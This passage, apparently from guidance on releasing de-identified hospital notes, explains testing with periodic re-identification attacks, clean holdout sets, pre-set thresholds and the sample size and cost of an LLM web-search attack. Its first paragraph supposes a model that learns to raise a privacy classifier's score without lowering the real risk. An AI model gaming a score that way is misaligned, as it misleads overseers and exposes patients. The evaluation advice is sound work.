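The periodic attacks show whether the classifier's score still tracks the risk. If the score keeps improving while attackers identify as many people as before, the model has probably learned to raise the score without reducing the risk. Developers can then add the successful attacks to the classifier's training data, as long as they test the retrained classifier on different cases.

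Developers shouldn't tune on the release test. If a model fails and they fix the failures they saw, the same cases no longer give a fair estimate, so the next attempt needs new cases. The hospital should also set its thresholds before it sees the results, for example no surviving direct identifiers and an upper bound below 0.1% for each reader.

Establishing that bound would require testing about 3,000 patients with no successful attacks. Lermen and colleagues reported that their web-searching attack cost one to four dollars per attempt, so the test would cost $3,000 to $12,000 for each attacker, which is affordable before a major release. A small hospital may not have enough suitable patients. It could then claim only a weaker bound, and might reasonably keep the notes in a controlled system instead of sending out copies.
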